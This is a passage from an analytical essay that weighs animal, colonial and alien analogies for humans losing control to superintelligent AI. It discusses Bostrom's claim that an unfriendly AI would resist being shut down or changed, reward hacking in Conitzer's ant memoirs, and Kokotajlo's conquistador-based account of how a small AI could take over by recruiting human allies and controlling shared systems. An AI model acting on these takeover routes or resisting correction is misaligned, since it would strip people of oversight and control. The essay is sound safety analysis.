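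These limits matter more for economic growth than for control, because a machine could gain power over people by directing equipment that already exists. Vinding finds this extremely difficult to imagine, because so many people run the world's infrastructure together. That is a good reason to doubt that machines would seize control suddenly, but it matters less if people gradually let machines run things because the machines do it more cheaply.

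The argument also treats intelligence as a single quantity, so that a mind with more of it is ahead in every way that matters. One popular scale puts rats at 30, chimpanzees at 60, the average person at 98 and Einstein at 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. Vinding tests the idea against chess, where ratings predict results. A beginner is rated about 300, the best human rating ever is 2882, and the best possible player is estimated at around 3600. In chess, at least, the range among humans is much wider than the gap between the best human and the best possible player.

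By the same figures, a wide range of human ability would help little. A player rated 700 points below an opponent scores about 1.5 points in a hundred games. A machine could therefore win nearly every time without being as far above people as people are above beginners. However, chess players start with equal pieces, and a player given an extra queen can beat a much stronger opponent. Humans would start with most of the world's property and all of its governments, and we can't tell from ability alone how long that lead would last.

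Computer scientists have a formal way to put intelligence on one scale. Genewein and colleagues use the Legg-Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over every task a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. But two systems can have the same score even if one is excellent at designing proteins and poor at persuading people, and the other is the reverse. Genewein and colleagues accept that the abilities of real systems may be "jagged" in this way. Control over people probably depends on some abilities much more than others. For example, a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but this gives it no control over people.

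### Whether general intelligence pays

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) asks whether general intelligence is a great advantage, measuring success by how long a lineage lasts. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without anything resembling general intelligence.

Klotz treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76 per cent of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to burrow or live in water. Mammals evolved larger brains afterwards, as they spread into places the dinosaurs had left. He also cites a 2016 finding by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and have smaller litters. He argues that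 only humans have created threats to their own survival on the scale of nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The comparison with horseshoe crabs sets one species against a whole group of related species, and a fairer one would use a single species of horseshoe crab. None of the animals the asteroid killed had general intelligence, so their deaths cannot show whether it would have helped. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, but notes that no generally intelligent species has yet shown it can prevent its own extinction. He also acknowledges that he chose lineages that survived, and that many others without intelligence have disappeared.

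The gorilla argument is about control, so it can hold even if Klotz is right about survival. He agrees that humans dominate other species now, and a species can dominate others for a short time and then destroy itself. Even a few centuries of control would be long enough to decide the gorillas' fate. Klotz's argument counts more heavily against the assumption that whoever gains control will keep it. He also raises a danger that the gorilla comparison leaves out. He thinks that even a well-aligned system would inherit the tendency of intelligent beings to change their surroundings in ways they cannot predict.

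The finding about large brains bears on the second premise because gorillas are intelligent animals that breed slowly. Rats are less intelligent but live successfully in human cities, partly because they breed fast, so the gap in intelligence cannot fully explain why gorillas are in danger. Humans also breed slowly and share this weakness, but AI systems would not, since copying a program involves no pregnancy or childhood.

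### The apes did not build us

Even if intelligence did give humans control, the conclusion about machines would still depend, as with Vinge's rabbits, on how the more intelligent party came into being. AI developers try to design, train and inspect their systems and to choose which versions to keep, but the ancestors of the apes did none of this with the human brain. Carlsmith has to add an invention that never took place when he advises that chimpanzees "should be careful about inventing humans".

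Bostrom acknowledges this difference right after the sentence about gorillas, where he writes that humans have one advantage in that "we get to build the stuff". People could in principle build a superintelligence that protects human values. He opens the book with a fable that fits this situation better. Some sparrows decide that an owl would be useful for building nests and looking after their young, and most of them fly off to find an egg. A few stay behind to work out how to tame an owl, and discover that this is very hard without one to practise on. The sparrows choose to bring a stronger animal into their home, and they have a chance to shape it beforehand. But Bostrom made up the story and left it unfinished, so it provides no evidence about how such an arrangement turns out.

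Bostrom adds three claims about machines to the gorilla analogy to argue that superintelligence is a serious danger. Controlling what a superintelligence does looks quite difficult, humans will probably get only one chance to do it, and an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences. The gorillas' situation is not evidence for any of these claims. For example, whether humans get only one chance depends on whether developers can first practise on weaker systems and whether the lessons still apply to stronger ones.

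Bostrom defended the last claim in 2015 by asking why the chimpanzees hadn't "flicked the off switch to humanity". His answer, which AI Impacts quotes, is that humans can anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this better. However, chimpanzees never had such a switch or any other control over humans, so their case doesn't show whether a party that starts with control, as people would with AI, would lose it. A machine would have to get past people who already own the data centres and know that they may need to turn it off.

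Ngo puts the missing steps into the argument as premises of their own:

1. People will build AI systems much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those systems will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale, long-term goals.
3. By default, their goals will conflict with what people want, because human desires are complex and the tools for shaping AI goals are inadequate.
4. Such systems would gain control of humanity's future.

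Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second. He judges each premise on the assumption that those before it in the argument are true. The second premise needs no argument in the ape case, because evolution had already given humans strong aims of their own. Ngo writes that human success also required a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", and concedes that he may have relied too much on human examples when arguing about AI goals.

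The conclusion depends on four premises, which also limits how likely it can be. Ngo gives no figures, but if each premise had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50 per cent each, it would be about 6 per cent. Even the lower figure would be large for a danger of this size, though neither would justify saying that humans will lose control.

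The history of the apes supports the claim that humans could lose control. It shows that one species can come to decide the fate of its closest relatives without planning to, and that greater physical strength doesn't protect them. Anyone who thinks that humans must stay in charge because they are in charge now has to explain why machines would be an exception. The stronger claim, that humans will lose control, needs evidence about how AI systems acquire goals and how well people can correct them.

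Losing control is also different from coming to harm. If developers built a superintelligence that protected human values and that nobody could overrule, the fate of humanity would still depend on what it did. Bostrom's sentence about gorillas would then be true of people, even though they might live very well. To remain in control as well as safe, people would need to be able to stop or correct the system.

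### Who acts on each side

Humans have never acted towards gorillas as one party with one plan, although talk of a first and a second species makes each side sound like one. Loggers, poachers, park rangers and ministries want different things, and gorillas live with the combined result. Gorillas can't take advantage of these divisions, because they can't make an agreement with the rangers against the loggers.

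People might be able to use divisions among AI systems, for instance by having one system check another's work. How well that works depends on what the systems are like. Genewein and colleagues describe one possibility in which huge numbers of nearly identical copies share what they know and cooperate closely, and another in which many different systems specialise and interact through markets. The second gives people a better chance of finding an ally among the systems, although rival systems could also make deals that leave people out.

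Divisions among humans could help the machines in turn. Ngo includes political and economic cooperation among the factors that would decide whether AI systems gain control. A company that earns money from a system may resist a government that wants to shut it down, and two rival governments may each keep running a system they doubt because the other has one too. Some people would then be working to keep the machines switched on, so the machines would not need to defeat humanity as a whole.

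## Ants, pets, livestock and wildlife: how the stronger party behaves

If machines came to decide what happens to people, as people now decide what happens to gorillas, it would still be unclear how the machines would treat people. Vinge suggests that extinction may not be the worst outcome, and adds, "Think of the different ways we relate to animals."

Vinge doesn't list those ways, but he goes on to imagine minds about as able as human ones, which a superintelligence might want as components. Some might only process signals. Others might seem very human, but be so single-minded that doctors in 1993 would have put them in a mental hospital. It might be that none of them are flesh-and-blood people, but they might still be the closest thing to humans in their world.

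People use cattle, ignore some animals, keep others for company and protect a few. Analogies based on these four relations all assume that control has already passed to the stronger party, but they lead to different forecasts.

| Relation | Example | What the stronger party wants | What the animal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Ants | Something unrelated to the animal | Staying out of the way |
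| Keeping | Dogs | The animal's company | The owner's affection and judgement |
| Use | Cattle | A product or a service | Being worth more than it costs |
| Protection | Mountain gorillas | The survival of the species | The protector's continued interest |

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect a superintelligence to treat humans tolerably sometimes suggest that it would trade with them rather than kill them. A common retort is "We don't trade with ants". The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) argues that this retort is wrong about ants.

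Grace disputes the retort's suggestions that ants have nothing people would pay for and that people could simply take anything ants did have. Robbing a nest would yield some dirt and a little food. But ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the inside of pipes and the outside of tall buildings, carrying glue to a crack, or checking for smoke inside a wall. Farmers have used ants against crop pests since about AD 400. People can't get this work done by killing the ants, so being stronger doesn't remove the need for a deal.

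Grace then works out whether people could afford the ants' wages. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She raises the daily wage to $5 because the ants might need more than subsistence to give up foraging.

She estimates how much work they would do by starting with meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If a colony needs three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, it moves about 70 grams a day. She guesses that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so a colony could clear them in a day, for about $5. A person in the United States charges about $35 an hour for light cleaning, so $5 would buy less than nine minutes.

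These are rough guesses. The colony that strips the carcass may have fewer than a million ants, and on Grace's figures the ants would eat 2 kilograms of sugar to clear away 50 grams of crumbs. The cafeteria's managers might also object on hygiene grounds. But she deliberately chose a job that people do easily, and ants should have a much larger advantage inside a pipe. Her argument holds as long as there are some jobs for which both sides would prefer a deal to no deal, and there probably are.

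Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them, so there is no way to tell ants what to do or let them know that payment will follow. She allows that even with a shared language, ants might lack the necessary concepts, or the memory or stable identity to keep a promise they made five minutes ago. Humans and AI systems, in contrast, can already talk to each other.

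A superintelligence might still find human concepts too crude for conversation. Grace replies that useful trade needs very few concepts. If people could tell ants just one thing, to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would gain. By Bartha's test, her reply defeats the retort. People don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, and that explanation doesn't apply to a superintelligence and people.

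### Talking is not enough

Grace raises a difficulty for anyone who finds this reassuring. Ants can do many things that people can't, but eventually there may be nothing people can do that AI systems can't. People would then be less useful to the machines than talking ants would be to us. She adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, so people might have niche jobs for some time after losing control. Whether anyone would still employ them after that depends on comparative advantage and upkeep cost rather than on intelligence.

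Even a party with no skills can be worth paying to move out of the way, as Grace points out. Suppose poisoning a nest would cost a householder $20, and moving would cost the ants the equivalent of $1. Any payment between those amounts leaves both better off than poisoning does. But if the householder can convince the ants that the poison is coming, they will leave without being paid. Grace's simplest example of a useful message to ants, "go over there and we won't kill you", is a threat. A shared language makes threats possible as well as offers, and the weaker party gets paid only if it has some bargaining power.

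Humans can already communicate with some animals but rarely trade with them. A shepherd can direct a sheepdog by whistling, and a well-trained dog may sell for thousands of pounds, but the money goes to the breeder or trainer, while the dog gets food and a place to sleep. Treats resemble wages, but the trainer decides how many to give, and the dog can't leave to work for someone else. When an animal is too unruly to command, people breed from more obedient ones. Over many generations, this helped turn wolves into dogs.

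Slavery shows the same thing without any gap in intelligence. Enslaved people could speak to their owners and do valuable work, but the owners used force to avoid paying for it. Communication may be necessary for trade, but the weaker party also has to be able to refuse. Grace shows that the ant comparison is a bad reason to rule out trade with AI, but not that machines with complete control would choose to trade with people rather than command them.

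### Humans in the service of ants

Trade would matter less if the machines already wanted to help. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 book on AI ethics, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that they do and asks whether that would be enough. He reverses the usual comparison and imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans with their interests, meaning that the humans do what the ants want in the ants' own terms, rather than what humans would consider good for ants. Seven short memoirs by imaginary humans describe different versions of this arrangement.

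In the first memoir, the humans build bridges for their ant colonies and kill anteaters with spears. They do these tasks well but never study anything else, so they know nothing about infectious disease. When the ants start dying in large numbers, the humans carry on with their tasks while the colonies collapse.

The humans in the second memoir are free to act as they like, and they get deep satisfaction from killing an anteater close to a colony, so they cover much of the land with anteater farms. They drop each anteater beside a colony and spear it, sometimes after it has eaten many ants. Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, where a system scores well on its measure of success while defeating the measure's purpose. Most stories about reward hacking describe a mistake that people could have foreseen, but Conitzer's ants couldn't have foreseen the farms, and nobody could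 explain the farms to them afterwards.

The next three memoirs restrict the humans in order to prevent such surprises, and a fungus kills the ants each time.

- The humans may study in their spare time, but on the ants' behalf they do only the familiar jobs. They identify the fungus, and then have even more time to study because there are fewer ants to look after.
- The humans may only give the ants information. They manage to tell them where food and predators are, but can't explain infection. This corresponds to proposals for an AI that only answers questions.
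- The humans may act on what they learn, but only in ways that the ants would recognise. They can steer an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't develop an antifungal, because no ant could understand what they were doing.

The sixth memoir gives the humans much more freedom, as long as they never alter the Ant Hill, which is sacred. Their laboratories cover Mars, and they are spreading through the galaxy to protect the ants from disease, meteorites and eventually the ageing sun. The ants are safe on Earth and don't know what a planet is. Conitzer suggests that they might have liked to settle other planets themselves, but that would have required a slightly different kind of ant hill, so the humans can't offer it.

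In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. After some controversy, it decides that some of them would want to travel at close to the speed of light so that they could watch other colonies develop quickly. An engineer works on a spaceship for them. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand the options would no longer be the same kind of creature. If the Council gave up and maximised the ants' pleasure minus their pain instead, it would be following its own view of what is good for ants.

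Conitzer concludes that many current approaches to alignment don't seem adequate for an AI that is to people as people are to ants. His memoirs suggest that helpers who keep to what the ants understand can't save them from the fungus, while helpers who go beyond it may build anteater farms or end up making the ants' decisions for them. Simply obeying the ants doesn't solve this, because they don't know what to ask for.

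He grants that ants could never have brought such a situation about, and that ants and humans both evolved, whereas people build AI. He doesn't think these differences matter for his purpose, because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it. He also warns that readers' sympathy for other humans may distort their judgement of a galaxy full of them, since the humans in the story represent machines. He leaves out the possibility that people might improve their own minds or merge with AI, which would make them less like the ants.

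The comparison applies only to AI that is vastly more capable than people in every way. Conitzer thinks many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind, such as a system that far surpasses people in a few abilities or imitates them without much understanding. Their methods may suit those systems, which could still be very dangerous. He is less persuaded that superintelligence might be only slightly beyond human understanding. As some evidence against this, he says that people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics a century after it was first developed.

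The quantum example can also support the opposite conclusion. Engineers use quantum physics to build lasers and computer chips, whether or not it feels natural to them. People know that some things are beyond them, and they have ways of coping that ants lack. A patient who knows no chemistry can ask a doctor to cure an infection, ask about the side effects and notice whether the treatment works. Similarly, people could authorise a machine to use a remedy they would never have thought of. This is risky, because instructions that specified a result and left the method open produced the anteater farms. People would be better off than the ants as long as they could judge the results and stop the machine. If they couldn't judge some results even afterwards, they would be in the same position as the ants.

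### Pets: affection and control

Pet owners, like the Council, have to guess what would be best for those in their care. A dog can show that it is hungry or frightened, but it can't decide whether to have an operation. Many owners take great trouble over these decisions and grieve when the animal dies. People who expect humans to lose control may see being kept by something fond of us as one of the better outcomes.

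In the most hopeful part of his essay, Vinge imagines some humans turning themselves into superhuman minds. He hopes they would give "benign treatment" to those who stayed as they were, perhaps even letting them appear to be the "masters of godlike slaves". Some cat owners joke that they serve their cats in a similar way. The cat decides when the door opens and which chair it will sleep on, but the owner decides where the cat lives, whether it can have kittens and when a vet should put it down. People in Vinge's arrangement might be content and well looked after, but they would have control only if the godlike servants had to stop when told to.

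Dogs show how much control a keeper can have. Breeders decide which dogs mate, and vets in the United States neuter most pet dogs. Bulldog breeders selected for flat faces and large heads, so many bulldogs struggle to breathe and most bulldog puppies are born by caesarean section. The breeders didn't intend this harm, and many were devoted to the breed. But the dogs had no say, and the breeders followed their own idea of how a bulldog should look.

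Breeding has changed what dogs want as well as how they look. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding only the tamest foxes from fur farms, and within a few decades many of their descendants sought out human company. This is the reverse of AI alignment, because the stronger party shapes the aims of the weaker one. A machine that kept people might change what they want by encouraging some of them to have children, or much faster by influencing how children grow up. The people it produced might be happy with their lives, as many dogs seem to be, but their ancestors might not have considered this a good outcome.

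The comparison with pets is weakest where it assumes that the machine would be fond of people. People are probably fond of dogs partly because they evolved to care for their own infants, and many dogs have large eyes and playful habits that draw out the same response. A machine would have no such history. Its makers might try to give it a similar fondness for people, which wolves could never have done to humans. If they succeeded, the machine would treat people more kindly but would still own them.

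Human affection for pets also goes mainly to particular animals with a home, and many shelters kill dogs that nobody adopts. A superintelligence that became attached to the people it dealt with might feel nothing for other people.

### Livestock: the cost of being useful

Livestock far outweigh all the other large animals that people have taken charge of. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues estimate in *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) that humans and their domesticated mammals together weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as all wild mammals. The combined weight of humans and domesticated mammals has since risen to about 1,100 million tonnes. According to the Weizmann Institute, where Greenspoon works, much of this increase came from domesticated mammals, whose weight rose by about 400 per cent.

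Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that land mammals, including humans and livestock, weigh about 4.5 times as much in total as they did before the great extinctions of large animals that began in the last ice age. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* cautions that many media reports largely ignored how uncertain the prehistoric figure is. The increase since 1850 is better documented, and is enough to show how well domesticated species have done in sheer quantity.

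Chickens have done badly by standards other than their numbers. Farmers kill more than 70 billion of them a year, most only a few weeks old. There are so many chickens because they are useful to people, which is also why their lives are short and crowded. Like the first human farmers, they multiplied without living well. Anyone who argues that people would be safe from a superintelligence as long as they had something to offer should say whether they mean that people would multiply or that they would live well.

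Honeybees fare slightly better. Beekeepers take their honey, often replace it with sugar syrup, and truck the hives to orchards that need pollinating. But a colony can leave an unsuitable hive, which gives the keeper a reason to make the hive tolerable. Some beekeepers clip the queen's wings to make leaving harder. This suggests that usefulness protects a weaker party mainly when that party can also leave. The ants in Grace's cafeteria could leave and go back to foraging.

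It is hard to say what product a superintelligence would want from human bodies. A person gives off about 100 watts of heat, but all of it comes from food, so raising people for energy would waste most of the energy used to feed them. Human labour is a more plausible product, at least until machines can do the same work for less.

Vinge's version avoids this problem because his useful minds are artificial. Engineers or machines could build them for a particular job, copy the ones that did it best and give them no wish to do anything else. No farmer has that much control over a cow. The forecast is also different, because the minds in the position of livestock would be new, not the people alive today. Some people would regard such minds as humanity's descendants and be horrified. Others would still care most about the fate of the original humans, which Vinge says little about in this passage.

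### Wildlife: indifference and protection

People often harm wild animals as a side effect of doing something else. Ants have survived this fairly well, because they are small and can live under a pavement, but wild mammals have declined sharply. Greenspoon's figures, as reported by the Weizmann Institute, show that their combined weight on land and at sea has fallen from about 200 million tonnes to about 60 million since 1850. According to Our World in Data, wild mammals have lost roughly 85 per cent of their biomass over the past 100,000 years.

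Hunting explains part of this decline, so indifference isn't the only cause. But a farmer who clears a forest to plant soya may have nothing against the animals in it. What happens to the animals depends on how much of their land or water people want. A forecast based on indifference therefore depends on how much a superintelligence would need. If it could get everything it wanted from a few power stations, it might leave people alone, as a householder ignores the ants at the end of the garden. If it wanted most of the world's farmland or sunlight, people would be in the same position as the forest animals.

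Some wild species do well in a world that humans run. Deer and boars make up almost half the biomass of wild land mammals, according to a study by Greenspoon and colleagues cited by Our World in Data. Both can eat many kinds of food and live in landscapes that people have altered. Gorillas do neither as easily, which is one reason they need protection.

In the Virunga mountains, on the borders of Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, poachers and farmers had reduced the mountain gorilla population to about 250 by the early 1980s. Rangers now follow many of the groups every day and remove snares, and vets go into the forest to treat injured animals. By 2016 the population had risen to about 600. Tourism helps pay for this work. Rwanda charges foreign visitors $1,500 each for about an hour with a gorilla family.

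The recovery is good evidence that a stronger species can decide to protect a weaker one and succeed. It also counts against the simplest version of the gorilla argument, in which losing control means losing everything. But the recovery happened because people's preferences changed, including what tourists would pay to see, and not because of anything the gorillas did.

Protection can also end when the protector wants something else. Hunters wiped out the Arabian oryx, a white desert antelope, in the wild by 1972. Zoos had bred a small captive herd, and conservationists released some of its descendants in Oman in 1982. The government of Oman, which had no quarrel with the oryx, later reduced their sanctuary by 90 per cent and planned to look for oil there. Poachers also took many of the animals. In 2007 UNESCO removed the sanctuary from its list of World Heritage sites.

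Conservation also usually puts the survival of a species or an ecosystem ahead of the interests of individual animals. Conservationists in New Zealand poison rats and stoats to save native birds, and managers of many reserves shoot deer when there are too many for the land. By the standard that makes the mountain gorillas a success, a superintelligence could protect humanity by keeping a few thousand people in a pleasant valley, but nearly everyone alive today would consider that a catastrophe.

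### Choosing the animal

The stronger party's intelligence does not determine which of these relations it will have with the weaker one. The gap in ability between people and rabbits is the same everywhere, but people treat rabbits differently depending on what they want. Families keep them as pets, and farmers raise them for meat. Australian scientists released a virus in 1950 to kill rabbits as pests. In Spain, conservationists release rabbits into the countryside to feed the endangered Iberian lynx.

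Nobody knows how a superintelligence would regard humans. A writer who compares future humans with pets assumes that the machines will be fond of them, while a comparison with ants assumes that the machines won't care. The rest of the forecast follows from that assumption. The forecast may be reasonable, but facts about dogs or ants aren't evidence for it.

How people treat animals on average doesn't settle the matter either, because the average depends on how the animals are counted. People have domesticated perhaps two dozen of the more than 6,000 species of mammal, so by number of species the usual relation is some mixture of indifference and protection. By weight, wild mammals are only about one-twentieth of all mammals, and if humans are left out, the usual relation is use. Including insects would shift the answer back towards indifference. None of these ways of counting is obviously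 the right one for predicting what a machine would do.

In a world with many AI systems, different systems might treat people in different ways, just as people keep some rabbits as pets, farm others and leave others in the wild. One system might need human workers and treat them accordingly, while another looked after the people in its care and a third ignored people altogether. A person's fate would then depend on which system was in charge where they lived, and comparing all of humanity with one kind of animal would miss this.

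People also have an advantage over the animals in these cases because they can compare the possible relations while still in control, and can try to influence which one they enter or refuse them all. The wolves that first fed near human camps may have helped to domesticate themselves, but they couldn't have foreseen the bulldog or tried to prevent it. Each analogy starts with the stronger party already in charge, so it leaves out the period in which people would have the most say.

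## Conquest, colonisation and first contact

In the conquest analogy, two societies that developed separately meet, and one is far stronger. The stronger newcomers stand for AI systems, and the society they find stands for humanity. Both sides were human in every historical case, so these cases show how much power a group can gain without being a more intelligent species. Unlike the farmers who displaced foragers, the conquerors had leaders who set out to rule.

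### Small forces and large empires

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) uses three conquests from the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI system could take over without godlike technology. He is responding to people who think an AI system would need such technology because it would begin in a laboratory with no army and little money, and would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined.

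Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. By 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, and governed through him and later through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

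Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region with a tiny share of its resources, a moderate lead in technology and skill, and little prior knowledge of the place. The conquerors even fought one another. Cortés had no authority for his expedition and had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him. Kokotajlo concludes that a takeover by a small AI system in "mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think, though he adds that the cases don't prove anything about AI.

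The Spanish forces were about as small as Kokotajlo says. The historian James Lockhart also counts 168 men among Atahualpa's captors in *The Men of Cajamarca*. But neither force won alone. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so roughly 1 per cent of his army was Spanish. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that had fought the Aztecs for decades. In Peru, Pizarro had the support of the Huanca and the Cañari, whom the Incas had conquered.

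Spanish accounts may have obscured this. Gardiner writes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and treated the native population as childlike. The historian Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that the familiar story of a few hundred Spaniards leaves out most of the people who fought on their side.

Kokotajlo makes the allies central to his later version of the argument. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. For AI, he suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans, one with AI advisers. That group wins, and by the end the advisers have become the real rulers, with human followers who put down any rebellion.

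The Tlaxcalans had sensible reasons for joining Cortés. They defeated an old enemy, and Spain treated them better than its other subjects for generations, but they still ended up under Spanish rule. A government or company that used a powerful AI system against its rivals might have equally good reasons and make the same mistake.

### Technology, experience and disease

Kokotajlo tests whether technology explains the conquests by imagining that Cortés gave all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts they would have taken over Mexico, so he adds a second cause, strategic and diplomatic cunning, which he attributes to experience. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could learn from Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent a century building forts around Africa. The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with invaders of this kind.

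The thought experiment shows what Kokotajlo expects, but it isn't evidence. Besides differing in experience from the Spaniards, the local warriors would have belonged to one side in the region's old quarrels. The Spaniards were outsiders, which may have made it easier for them to recruit allies from several sides.

Before reading further history, Kokotajlo guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that steel armour would rank first among the technologies, followed by horses, steel weapons and guns, with only 20 per cent confidence in the exact order. He later noted that many Spaniards gave up metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. If modest advantages were enough for the Spanish, he argues, an AI system might need only better software for drones, cyberattacks and propaganda, without any new physical technology.

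Critics replied that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Kokotajlo first added the caveat that small forces can win "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three history books. He points out that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had entered the capital, and that it struck Cortés's allies too. The defenders still fought fiercely in the last battle. Disease played no part in Afonso's success.

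The caveat about disease should have stayed, because none of the three cases shows a small force conquering an empire that disease had not already disrupted. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan, less than three months into his reign, before the final siege. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his chosen heir a few years before Pizarro arrived. Two other sons then fought the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Afonso succeeded without an epidemic, but he took ports and did not conquer the great inland states.

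Disease probably did even more to keep the Spanish in power. Over the following century, epidemics and harsh treatment reduced the native population of central Mexico by perhaps 80 or 90 per cent, which made it much harder for former allies to resist when the Spanish broke their promises. An AI takeover would need some other source of disruption.

### Failed expeditions and surviving states

Picking three successful conquerors from the many in history who tried can make conquest look easy. Kokotajlo replies that three successes from one small corner of Europe can't be a coincidence, and that there weren't many failures. In his talk he guesses that six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

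Hernando de Soto's failure is more informative because he had the technology and experience that Kokotajlo uses to explain Pizarro's success. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru. In 1539 he landed in Florida with more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had taken to meet Atahualpa. He died on the Mississippi, and about half his men reached Mexico in 1543 without having conquered anything. Afonso also failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, and Chinese fleets drove off the Portuguese in 1521 and 1522.

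Pizarro could give orders through Atahualpa because millions of people already obeyed the emperor and paid him in labour, whereas De Soto found no empire to take over. The Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no single ruler for the Spanish to kidnap, killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and kept most of their territory independent until the 1880s. Humanity has no emperor either, but it increasingly relies on shared systems for payments, electricity and computing, and whoever controlled those could give orders to a great many people at once.

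Several states also kept their independence in the nineteenth century, when Europe's technological lead was much greater. Ethiopia bought modern rifles from Europeans and defeated an Italian army at Adwa in 1896. Siam, now Thailand, gave up large territories to France and Britain but survived between their colonies, partly because each preferred a buffer to a border with the other. After American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, the country copied Western industry and weapons so quickly that it defeated Russia in 1905.

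These states are also selected by outcome, since by 1914 Europeans ruled all of Africa except Ethiopia and Liberia. But the survivors show that a weaker society can use time, access to the stronger side's technology and divisions among its opponents. People facing AI might have all three. Japan's success in catching up is the hardest part to apply to AI. Japanese engineers could learn everything that British engineers knew, whereas people might have to rely on other AI systems to match a superintelligence.

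### Trade and dispossession together

Writers who discuss whether a superintelligence would trade with people disagree about how much European colonists traded with Native Americans. Some say the colonists traded little compared with what they took. Others call this wildly mistaken and cite the trade in furs and deerskins, as well as the land colonists bought from Native nations. Massachusetts accepted wampum, shell beads made by coastal peoples, as legal money from 1637 to 1661.

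Both sides are right about part of the history, because trade and dispossession went together. Native hunters traded animal skins for guns, cloth and metal tools, often buying on credit. In 1773 the Creek and Cherokee gave up more than two million acres in Georgia to cancel debts to traders. Thomas Jefferson made this a policy in 1803, when he wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native Americans fall into debt, because they would then part with land to pay it off.

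Many of these exchanges were voluntary, and both parties may have gained from them at the time. But a long record of trade didn't protect the weaker party, because the colonists' population and military strength kept growing while they traded. *Raid or Trade?*, a 1994 study by the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney, links the later shift from treaties to warfare to the growth of a standing army, which made fighting less of a burden for the settlers who wanted the land. Someone who expects machines to trade with people therefore has to explain why the machines would keep trading once they could easily take what they wanted.

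### Aliens, immigrants and mercenaries

First contact with aliens has the same structure as these encounters but no historical record. Stephen Hawking drew on colonial history instead when he said in 2010 that a visit from aliens might turn out as Columbus's landing did for Native Americans. Used this way, the alien analogy adds no evidence to the colonial cases. It also assumes a large gap in power from the start, since any aliens who reached Earth would have technology that people lack. AI systems, however, start out weaker than the society that builds them.

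Stuart Russell uses aliens in *Human Compatible* to make a point about preparation. He imagines that a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to announce its arrival in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends back an out-of-office reply. His point requires only that the arrival would matter enormously and that people have some warning, whether or not the aliens are hostile.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has made the comparison several times. In September 2023 he said of AI that "instead of coming from outer space, it's coming from California" (Taylor, 2023, *'Sapiens' author says AI is an alien threat*). The main disanalogy is that humans are making AI themselves. By January 2026 he was calling AI systems immigrants. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) summarises a Davos talk in which he predicted that millions of them would arrive, take jobs, change cultures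 and perhaps be loyal to foreign companies or governments. He asked leaders whether their countries would recognise them as legal persons, able to own property and file lawsuits.

He has since become more cautious about such labels. In a Czech Television interview, reported in ČT24's *„Jsme krávy budoucnosti,“ míní historik Harari. Varuje před AI migranty*, he still warned of "AI migrants" far more alien than human ones, but doubted that AI is a new species in the sense of something extraterrestrial. He called it something wholly new that people try to classify with comparisons and metaphors. The headline of The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (9 October 2026) quotes him as saying, "Fascism isn't the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human", which still places the danger in how unlike people AI is.

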